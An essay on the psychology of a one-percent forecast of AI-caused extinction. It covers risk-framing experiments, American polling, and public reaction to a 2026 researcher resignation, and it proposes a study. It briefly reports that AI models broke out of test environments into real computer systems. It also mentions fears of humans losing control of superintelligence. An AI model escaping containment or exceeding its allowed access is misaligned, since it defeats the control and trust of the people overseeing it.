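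Eliminating a risk does get people's attention. Sunstein notes that people are much less enthusiastic about lowering a risk from 4% to 3% than from 1% to zero, although both remove one percentage point. Psychologists call this the certainty effect. It suggests that many people treat safety as a yes-or-no question.

The choice of words can also affect how a probability sounds. In the official vocabulary of the United Nations' climate panel, "exceptionally unlikely" means a probability of 0 to 1%, so an author who followed it could describe a one-percent chance of extinction that way. Bodenberger and Thommes (2025), in *Words or Numbers?*, tested some of the panel's phrases on 200 people in Britain, who named a selling price for lottery tickets that paid £2 if they won. People set lower prices when they read "likely" instead of 75%, for example. The difference appeared at medium and high probabilities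 but not at 1%, which gives little reason to think that replacing "1%" with "exceptionally unlikely" would change how people act. But the tickets could only win money, and people may respond differently when the phrase describes a disaster.

A risk can sound more serious when the number brings a victim to mind. LitCharts' study guide to *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, the book by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, gives his example of a 0.001% risk, which sounds safer than the same risk described as one child in 100,000 because people can picture the child.

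### A trip, a year or a lifetime

How large a risk sounds also depends on the period it covers. Sunstein describes a seat belt study that the psychologists Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein published in 1978. When people read that their chance of dying in an accident was 0.00000025 per trip, 90% said they would not wear a seat belt. At that rate, someone who makes 40,000 trips, a little over two a day for fifty years, has a one-percent chance of dying in an accident. Leaving the belt off seems reasonable on any single trip, but many people would want to reduce the risk over all those trips.

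Chaudhry and colleagues tested whether describing a risk over a longer period changes what people do. Earlier research, including a 2006 study by Keller, Siegrist and Gutscher, had examined only how serious a risk seemed. In one experiment, 2,076 people owned an imaginary house and decided in each of 15 rounds whether to insure it. Insurance cost 450 units of play money, and an uninsured flood would cost 45,000. Half the participants read that there was a 1% chance of a flood each year, and the other half read that there was a 26% chance of at least one flood in 30 years, which is the same risk. To make the decisions matter, the researchers paid about one participant in a hundred real money according to how they had played.

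In the first round, about 62% of the people who saw the yearly figure bought insurance. The 30-year figure raised that by 15 percentage points. The difference lasted through all 15 rounds, even though everyone learned after each round whether a flood had happened.

The effect was weaker among people who knew about floods. In a version with 1,019 residents of flood-prone American counties, 72% bought insurance when shown the yearly figure, and about 6 points more did when shown the 30-year figure. This difference disappeared for a round after an imaginary flood. When other residents saw both figures, the share who bought insurance was between the shares for either figure alone, so some of them had learned something useful from the 30-year figure.

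Making the period even longer had little additional effect. Compared with the yearly figure of 1%, a five-year figure of 5% raised purchases by 14 points, and a 200-year figure of 87% raised them by 17. Some people who had seen the five-year or ten-year figure also seemed to think the danger had passed once that many rounds went by without a flood, and purchases dipped in the next round.

Chaudhry and colleagues' last experiment comes closest to a forecast such as "one percent by 2100". They gave 2,303 people a total chance of a flood, ranging from 1% to 87%, over either 10 years or 200. At 1% over ten years, fewer than 40% bought insurance, compared with more than 55% at 10% over ten years. Refusing may have been sensible. A 1% chance over ten years is about 0.1% a year, and in the experiment this one copied, the basic premium was fair for a yearly risk ten times as high.

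For total probabilities below 50%, people bought insurance at much the same rate whether the risk was spread over ten years or 200. They responded to the percentage and mostly overlooked the number of years. This is harder to defend, because a 1% chance spread over 200 years carries about a twentieth of the yearly risk of a 1% chance spread over ten.

### The number of people who would die

The expected loss of 83 million lives will alarm only people who respond to the size of a loss as well as its probability.

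Perfors and Van Dam (2018), in *Human decision making in black swan situations*, gave 519 Americans between 3,000 and 7,000 points, worth ten cents per thousand, and had them choose between two gambles. The more profitable gamble had about a 15-in-10,000 chance of losing all their points. For some people, the other gamble had no chance of losing everything, and they slightly preferred it. For the rest, the other gamble had a 1-in-10,000 chance of losing everything, and most of them chose the more profitable one, even though they were about fifteen times as likely to lose everything with it.

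The number of points people could lose didn't affect their choices. But the sums were only 30 to 70 cents, so this may show only that people don't care much about a 40-cent difference. The more informative result is that people were willing to give up some profit for complete safety, but when both options could ruin them, most ignored how likely ruin was.

Perfors and Van Dam also asked people to plan 2,000 plays. Among those who faced two dangerous gambles and planned to play only one of them, a small majority still chose the more dangerous one. Over 2,000 plays, that gamble has a 95% chance of wiping out a player's points at least once, compared with 18% for the other. A player who lost everything could start earning again, so the plan was less reckless than it would be if ruin were permanent.

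Hsee and Rottenstreich (2004), in *Music, pandas, and muggers*, offer an explanation for why the size of a loss has so little effect on how people react to it. People who value something by calculation count each additional unit about as much as the last, while people who value it by feeling react to the kind of thing at stake and much less to how much of it there is. Someone who calculates will regard eight billion deaths as eight million times worse than a thousand, but someone who goes by feeling may be more upset by a single plane crash, with photographs of the passengers, than by a forecast of human extinction.

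People do not automatically see extinction as a special kind of loss either. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) put versions of Parfit's comparison to more than 2,500 people in Britain and the United States. Most agreed that humanity should prevent its extinction, but most did not think extinction was uniquely bad compared with a catastrophe that left survivors to rebuild. More people judged extinction uniquely bad when the researchers prompted them to consider the long-term consequences, or told them that the future would otherwise be extremely good. The majority's answer is not necessarily a mistake, but it suggests that Parfit's argument does not occur to most people unprompted.

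### What the experiments predict for "one percent by 2100"

In McClelland's experiment, which used real money, some bidders dismissed a one-percent chance of losing $40, and others worried about it more than the number warranted. People may split the same way over a one-percent chance of extinction, rather than settling on moderate concern. This is an inference, and the share of people on each side could be very different.

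Whether a one-percent chance of extinction worries someone probably depends on how vivid the danger seems. Like radon, AI is part of ordinary life, and many people like using it. In *Worst-Case Scenarios*, an article in The New Republic, Sunstein adds that people are far more likely to protect themselves when somebody reminds them of cases where things went wrong, and there is no past human extinction to remind them of. These are reasons to expect many people to be calm, but experiments on shocks and cancer suggest that a convincing film or a detailed scenario could alarm them. Even reassurance might alarm them, since Sunstein cites studies in which people became more worried after discussing a very unlikely danger, although most of what they heard was about how unlikely it was.

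Restating the period is unlikely to make the forecast sound more serious, because "by 2100" already covers most of a lifetime. Converting the forecast to a yearly risk of 1 in 7,400 should make it sound less serious, just as a yearly figure made flood insurance seem less worthwhile. People who overlook the period would also respond similarly to "one percent within ten years" and "one percent by 2100", although the first implies about seven times as much risk per year. If a widely quoted date such as 2030 passes safely, some of them may conclude that the danger is over, as people in the flood experiment seemed to do. The flood results are well tested, but none of those experiments involved insuring against an event that could happen only once and would leave no survivors.

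Kahneman's trick of describing a victim is hard to apply to extinction. People can imagine the one child in 100,000 who is harmed, but a one-percent chance of extinction does not mean that one person in a hundred will die. A writer could ask readers to imagine a hundred Earths and the death of everyone on one of them, though an imaginary planet probably moves people less than a child does.

Many people hear one percent just after hearing 10% or 25%, and the larger number may make the smaller one sound mild. The work on chemical plants, in which people could not judge a small probability without a comparison, gives this some indirect support. A reader whose only comparison is Hubinger's 10% may conclude that one percent is low, while a reader who had just learned what a one-percent crash rate would do to an airline might think it high. This is an inference, because the experiment did not present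 rival forecasts.

In an experiment that Sunstein describes, the economist Kip Viscusi gave people two rival accounts of the same danger, one low and one high, with one from industry and the other from government. People gave more weight to the high account, whichever side it came from. Readers who see one percent and 10% together might therefore move towards 10%, even if one percent sounds small beside it. The two effects could occur together, with some readers becoming more worried about AI and others relieved that the forecast they trust is the lower one.

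The certainty effect predicts weak support for measures that would reduce the risk without eliminating it. People who ask only whether they are safe will see little difference between a 1% chance of extinction and a 0.9% chance, even though the reduction would save millions of lives on average. If they also believe that doing without AI carries some risk of extinction, they may treat building AI and doing without it as equally dangerous and choose whichever has the larger benefits, as Perfors and Van Dam's results suggest, though those results come from people risking less than a dollar. Treating the two risks as equal would be a serious error if one were many times the other.

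The precision of "one percent" may itself be calming. Schade and colleagues found that more people were willing to pay something for protection when the probability was vague, and the chance of extinction from AI is extremely vague. If their result applies here, an official who says the risk is one percent will cause less concern than one who says it could be anywhere from 0.1% to 20% and that nobody knows how to narrow the range.

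## Have low estimates made people complacent about AI?

The laboratory results suggest that some people will dismiss a one-percent chance of extinction. Outside the laboratory, people might call low estimates of AI risk good news, take fewer precautions because of them, or do both. For example, a patient who hears that a lump is probably harmless may feel relieved and still go for the scan.

### Who has found a low figure comforting?

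It is hard to find a prominent person who cites a figure near one percent and then tells the public to relax. Harford comes close. In October 2026 he told readers that AIRO's models "do not foresee our imminent demise", since they put the chance of AI killing a billion or so people by 2030 at less than 0.5%. He also complained that AI was distracting people from nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. But he left readers to judge the risks for themselves, writing about catastrophes of every kind that readers "may or may not find this reassuring". He also wrote that preventing AI from killing everyone deserves a serious conversation.

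People with similar estimates of the risk can draw different conclusions. Rethink Priorities (2023), a research group that polls Americans about AI, quotes estimates of 2% from Scott Aaronson and 3% from William MacAskill. Aaronson has said he would accept a risk of up to 2%, so AI development is just within the limit he set. MacAskill has spent years urging people to work on reducing such risks.

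Others have used low figures to argue for action. Jones assumed a one-percent risk and concluded that far more should be spent on safety. The superforecasters of 2022 gave AI priority for most of the extra resources available, even though their median estimate of the risk was low. When the Forecasting Research Institute launched AIRO, it cited its experts' estimate of a 2% chance of a catastrophe by 2050 and still called understanding the risk and "taking appropriate action" one of the most consequential challenges facing humanity.

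The difference seems to depend on what people compare the figure with. Jones multiplied one percent by the value of the lives at stake, while Harford was responding to Hubinger's 10%. In a community that expects a high number, a low one can sound provocative. In *Dissolving AI Risk*, an essay for a prize contest, Bates calculated a 1.6% risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI and called this "a very radical claim", because even a move to 7% counted as a major change of view in the contest.

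People can also be calm about higher estimates. In September 2026 a columnist in The Irish Times started from a 10% chance of extinction by 2030, pointed out that this left an almost 90% chance of survival, and advised readers to make the most of it.

### What Americans believe and what they vote on

These are a handful of writers and forecasters, many of whom think about risk for a living. Polls are a better guide to public opinion, and they suggest that most Americans did not start from a low estimate.

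In June 2023 Rethink Priorities asked 2,407 American adults for the percentage chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The most common answer was about 1%, and 13% of people said there was no chance. But the median was 15%, and very high answers pulled the mean up to 26%. A one-percent forecast would be much lower than the estimates of about half the respondents.

In the same survey, 68% of adults said that in daily life they worried only a little, or not at all, about AI's harmful effects. Since half put the chance of extinction above 15%, at least 18% (50 + 68 − 100) gave an estimate that high and still worried little or not at all.

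The 15% may not be a firm belief. Two months earlier, Rethink Priorities had asked Americans to choose a phrase instead of giving a percentage, and 66% chose "not at all likely". Some people may have changed their minds, but changing a question's format can also greatly change the answers, as the 2022 tournament's organisers found with their "1 in X" question.

The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a more recent poll of 3,008 registered voters, taken between 29 May and 3 June 2026. About 27% thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. A quarter of all respondents thought extinction likely and did not name AI. The other figures in the table are calculated from these by subtraction.

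| Share of all voters | AI among top two issues | AI not among top two |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Think extinction likely | 2% | 25% |
| Everyone else | 4% | 69% |

About 7% of people who expected extinction made AI a top issue (2 out of 27), compared with about 5% of everyone else (4 out of 73). Because the published figures are rounded, the 7% could be anywhere from 4% to 11%, and there may be no difference between the groups.

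This is strong evidence against the simple explanation that people neglect AI because they think the risk is small. If that were the main reason, voters who think extinction is likely should be much more likely than others to put AI first, but more than nine in ten of them don't. Something other than a low estimate must explain why, and it may also explain why other voters don't.

The poll doesn't prove that low estimates are harmless. They could still discourage a few people who would otherwise act, and "likely" could mean 20% to one voter and 80% to another. The headline's "don't care" is also too strong, since a voter who could pick only two issues might have ranked AI third.

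Calling the public complacent is also a little unfair, because most people say they want precautions. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll released on 30 September, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. Given four options for the pace of AI, 47% wanted companies to slow down and 30% wanted them to stop building powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. Support for precautions may not depend much on fear of extinction. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) reports that people backed six proposed policies, including a "kill switch" for crises, whether or not they worried about catastrophe.

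The idea that low estimates cause complacency fits the people with the most power to take precautions even less well. Amodei has put the chance of things going very badly at 25%, and his company builds some of the most capable AI in the world. If complacency means doing less than one's own estimate warrants, someone who keeps building AI despite a 25% estimate has more to explain than someone whose estimate is 1%.

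### Ten days in September

Amodei had to explain that in September 2026. On the 8th, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced on X that he was resigning and leaving the industry. He wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". According to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), he said their safety work was inadequate for the pressure the companies were under, but did not call it fake. He also said that researchers who saw the danger carried on because they expected a rival to go faster if they stopped.

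Hubinger replied that Coxon was right and gave his figure of more than 10% within ten years. He added that he believed Anthropic was trying its best, but that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Solving alignment means finding a way to make such a system reliably do what people want.

Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an Associated Press story in Fortune. By 13 September the thread had 169 million views. In *I Agree With Jacob* (2026), the software blogger paddo calculates that this was 28 times as many as Jan Leike's announcement of his departure from OpenAI. Axios described an online panic among people who had just learned that AI researchers routinely discuss the odds of human extinction.

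Politicians and companies responded within days. Senator Bernie Sanders said he would introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence, and invited other senators to a briefing on AI's dangers. Paul Christiano, who had just joined OpenAI's board and its safety committee, wrote that he expected people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if companies built it without better alignment. According to paddo, Amodei largely sided with Coxon, but he then published a plan under which Anthropic would keep building.

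Public concern was high in the polls that followed. On 18 September, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, though they wanted development slowed rather than stopped. In the Quinnipiac poll, 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. In early October, 64% told another pollster that AI was developing too fast (Bull, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

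It is harder to say how much of this was new. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), based on a poll from 18 to 21 September, reported growing alarm. But Quinnipiac also asked whether AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives, and the answers had barely changed since March. In October 2025, almost a year before Hubinger's post, 53% of Americans told YouGov that AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) quotes that survey and adds that 85% of its chatbot users found chatbots at least somewhat helpful. The article gives the hypothetical example of someone who reads Hubinger's warning and, within the hour, asks a chatbot to draft an email.

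The alarm did not make AI a leading issue in the November midterm elections. In October, YouGov's *Inflation hits a new high as Americans' top issue* (2026) recorded more concern about prices than ever, and voters' top priorities in a Gallup poll were the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran (Saad, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*, 2026). PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026) reports that on election day about four in ten voters called the economy the country's most important issue and about three in ten chose the state of democracy, which left roughly three in ten for all other issues, including AI.

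### Does alarm begin somewhere between 1% and 10%?

Forecasts of around one percent had circulated for years without causing a panic, and a panic followed when someone said 10%. Treated as a natural experiment, the episode might suggest a threshold between the two figures, though that reading could be wrong.

But figures of 10% or more had also circulated for years without anything like this reaction. Hinton had said 10% to 20%, Elon Musk had gone as high as 20%, and Amodei had given Axios his 25% a year earlier. A number above 10% is therefore not enough to cause a panic by itself. It may not even be necessary, since Coxon's most quoted line contains no percentage. Axios reports that the story became "vastly more explosive" once Hubinger backed him, but Hubinger supplied more than a number. He led the work of making Anthropic's models safe, and he said plainly that AI could kill all humans,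 gave a date within most readers' lifetimes, and admitted that there was no plan.

The timing also mattered, probably a good deal. That summer OpenAI and Anthropic had announced, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of test environments and got into real computer systems. Harford isn't sure why this post drew such a reaction, but suggests the recent hack of the AI company Hugging Face, or perhaps Hubinger's "maniacally cheery exclamation mark". Anthropic was weeks from selling shares to the public, and Axios notes that many people took Hubinger's post for either a blunder or a sales pitch. Coxon was harder to dismiss in that way because he was leaving.

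AIRO's much lower forecasts appeared within days of Hubinger's post, but they make a poor comparison because they came from AI models run by a research institute and nobody had resigned over them. If the public ignored them, that would be weak evidence that the numbers were too small to frighten anyone.

To illustrate why the public was alarmed, Axios asks readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety telling passengers before take-off that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe, and that Boeing doesn't know how to fix it. Most passengers would object just as strongly to one in a hundred. If Hubinger had written ">1%" and changed nothing else in his post, much of the alarm would probably have followed anyway. This is a guess, but nothing in the episode makes the opposite more likely.

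Polling gives better evidence that people's reactions depend on who is warning them. Engagious tested the argument that people should worry about catastrophe because Musk, Altman and Amodei had warned of it, and found it fairly convincing to liberals but not to conservatives. The two groups have also diverged over time, although both had access to the same published estimates. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned about this rose from 42% in 2023 to 61%, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%.

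### Why people who expect the worst do so little

The simplest explanation for inaction is that people don't believe the figures, and some clearly don't. A week after Hubinger's post, Shendruk called his 10% "a hunch with a percent sign". She charted the 2022 tournament's medians for experts, superforecasters and the public, and dismissed the low ones as well as the high ones. But disbelief can't explain the quarter of voters who say extinction is likely and rank other issues higher, unless they didn't mean what they said. Some may not have, since it's easy to agree with a pollster.

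Questions about concern are even harder to interpret. A contributor to *Don't worry, there's still time to polarize it*, an online discussion of an earlier YouGov poll, pointed out that "how concerned are you" is ambiguous. People may answer according to how likely they think extinction is or how terrible it would be, so someone who thinks the chance is one in a million could honestly say "very concerned".

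In 2023, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) published a statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In a survey, 59% of Americans agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* followed up on that survey by asking a new sample to explain their answers, and sorted the objections by theme.

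| Reason for disagreeing | Share of those who disagreed |
| --- | --- |
| Other priorities matter more | 36% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
| People will keep AI under control | 8.8% |
| AI brings benefits | 8.8% |
| AI is not capable of such harm | 5% |

These themes don't include the view that the risk is real but small. The people who expected no extinction mostly just said it wouldn't happen, and nobody in the published comments cites a one-percent forecast. If low estimates had persuaded many Americans to relax by 2023, some sign of that ought to appear in these responses. But the sample was small, with roughly 340 people disagreeing, and someone who believed a low estimate might simply write that extinction won't happen.

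The most common objection, that other priorities matter more, is partly a response to the statement's wording, which encouraged people to compare AI with nuclear war. Many replied that AI was not as bad, but people can think that and still want something done about AI. But they also brought up problems that the statement didn't mention, especially climate change. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries, who considered AI less important than war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. Ranking AI low doesn't necessarily mean doubting the risk, since someone who can't pay the rent may put inflation first and still agree with all of Hubinger's post.

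People's sense that the danger was far off is a good explanation for their lack of concern in 2023, but a weaker one now. One respondent remembered writing a school or college paper about the dangers of AI in 1984 and noted that humanity was still here 39 years later. Another couldn't get Siri to take down a text message correctly. Fewer people could say that after the summer of 2026, yet AI still trailed far behind the cost of living as an election issue. Whether people have felt any effect themselves may matter more. Lakshya Jain, who runs The Argument's polling, thinks the danger stays theoretical until they do. He compares it to abortion, where opinion shifted sharply only after the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*.

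Trippenbach and colleagues found some support for this. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through years of warnings about extinction, then rose in August 2025 after news stories linking chatbots to suicides. When they tested messages on 1,063 people, those about jobs and children did best, and those about extinction did worst in every demographic group. They suggest that people shut out reminders of their own death. That may be right, but people may instead have found the other dangers easier to believe, and the message test can't distinguish between these explanations. The 169 million views of Coxon's thread also show that people will read about extinction, whether or not they act on it.

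Perhaps the most underrated explanation is that people see no obvious remedy. A voter who accepts Hubinger's estimate also learns from him that the experts have no plan, and from Coxon that each company expects the others to race ahead if it stops. The voter can do little about either. People do resist AI where they have some influence. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) cites a poll in which 72% opposed an AI data centre in their own community. The poll is only suggestive, because people also object to data centres over electricity bills.

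### The missing experiment

All of this evidence concerns people who already hold high or low estimates, and the two groups differ in many other ways. To find out whether a low estimate makes people less careful, a researcher would have to give similar people different estimates and see what they do.

In a simple version of the experiment, researchers would tell randomly chosen groups that the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 is 0.1%, 1% or 10%, and give a fourth group no number. The source, outcome and date would be the same for everyone. Participants would first give their own estimates, because the effect of hearing 1% depends on what a person already believed. The researchers would then offer them a chance to make a sacrifice, such as giving part of a $10 payment to safety research, and contact them a month later to see whether AI had moved up their list of priorities. If about 20%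 of people would normally give, detecting a rise to 25% would take around 1,100 people per group, or 4,400 in all. Repeating the experiment with two sources, a forecasting institute for half the participants and a departing employee for the rest, would double that number and show how much of September's alarm was due to who was speaking.

A cheaper study could build on The Argument's poll. If the pollsters can still reach the voters they surveyed in the spring, they could ask them the same two questions again and see whether those who became more worried after September also moved AI into their top two.

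Neither study would provide much evidence about officials, whose complacency would matter most. No country has thousands of senior regulators to divide into groups. A researcher could instead ask each of a few dozen to set a safety budget under several estimates. But officials who see 1% and 10% side by side will probably respond to the difference more sensibly than they would if they were given only one number, as usually happens.
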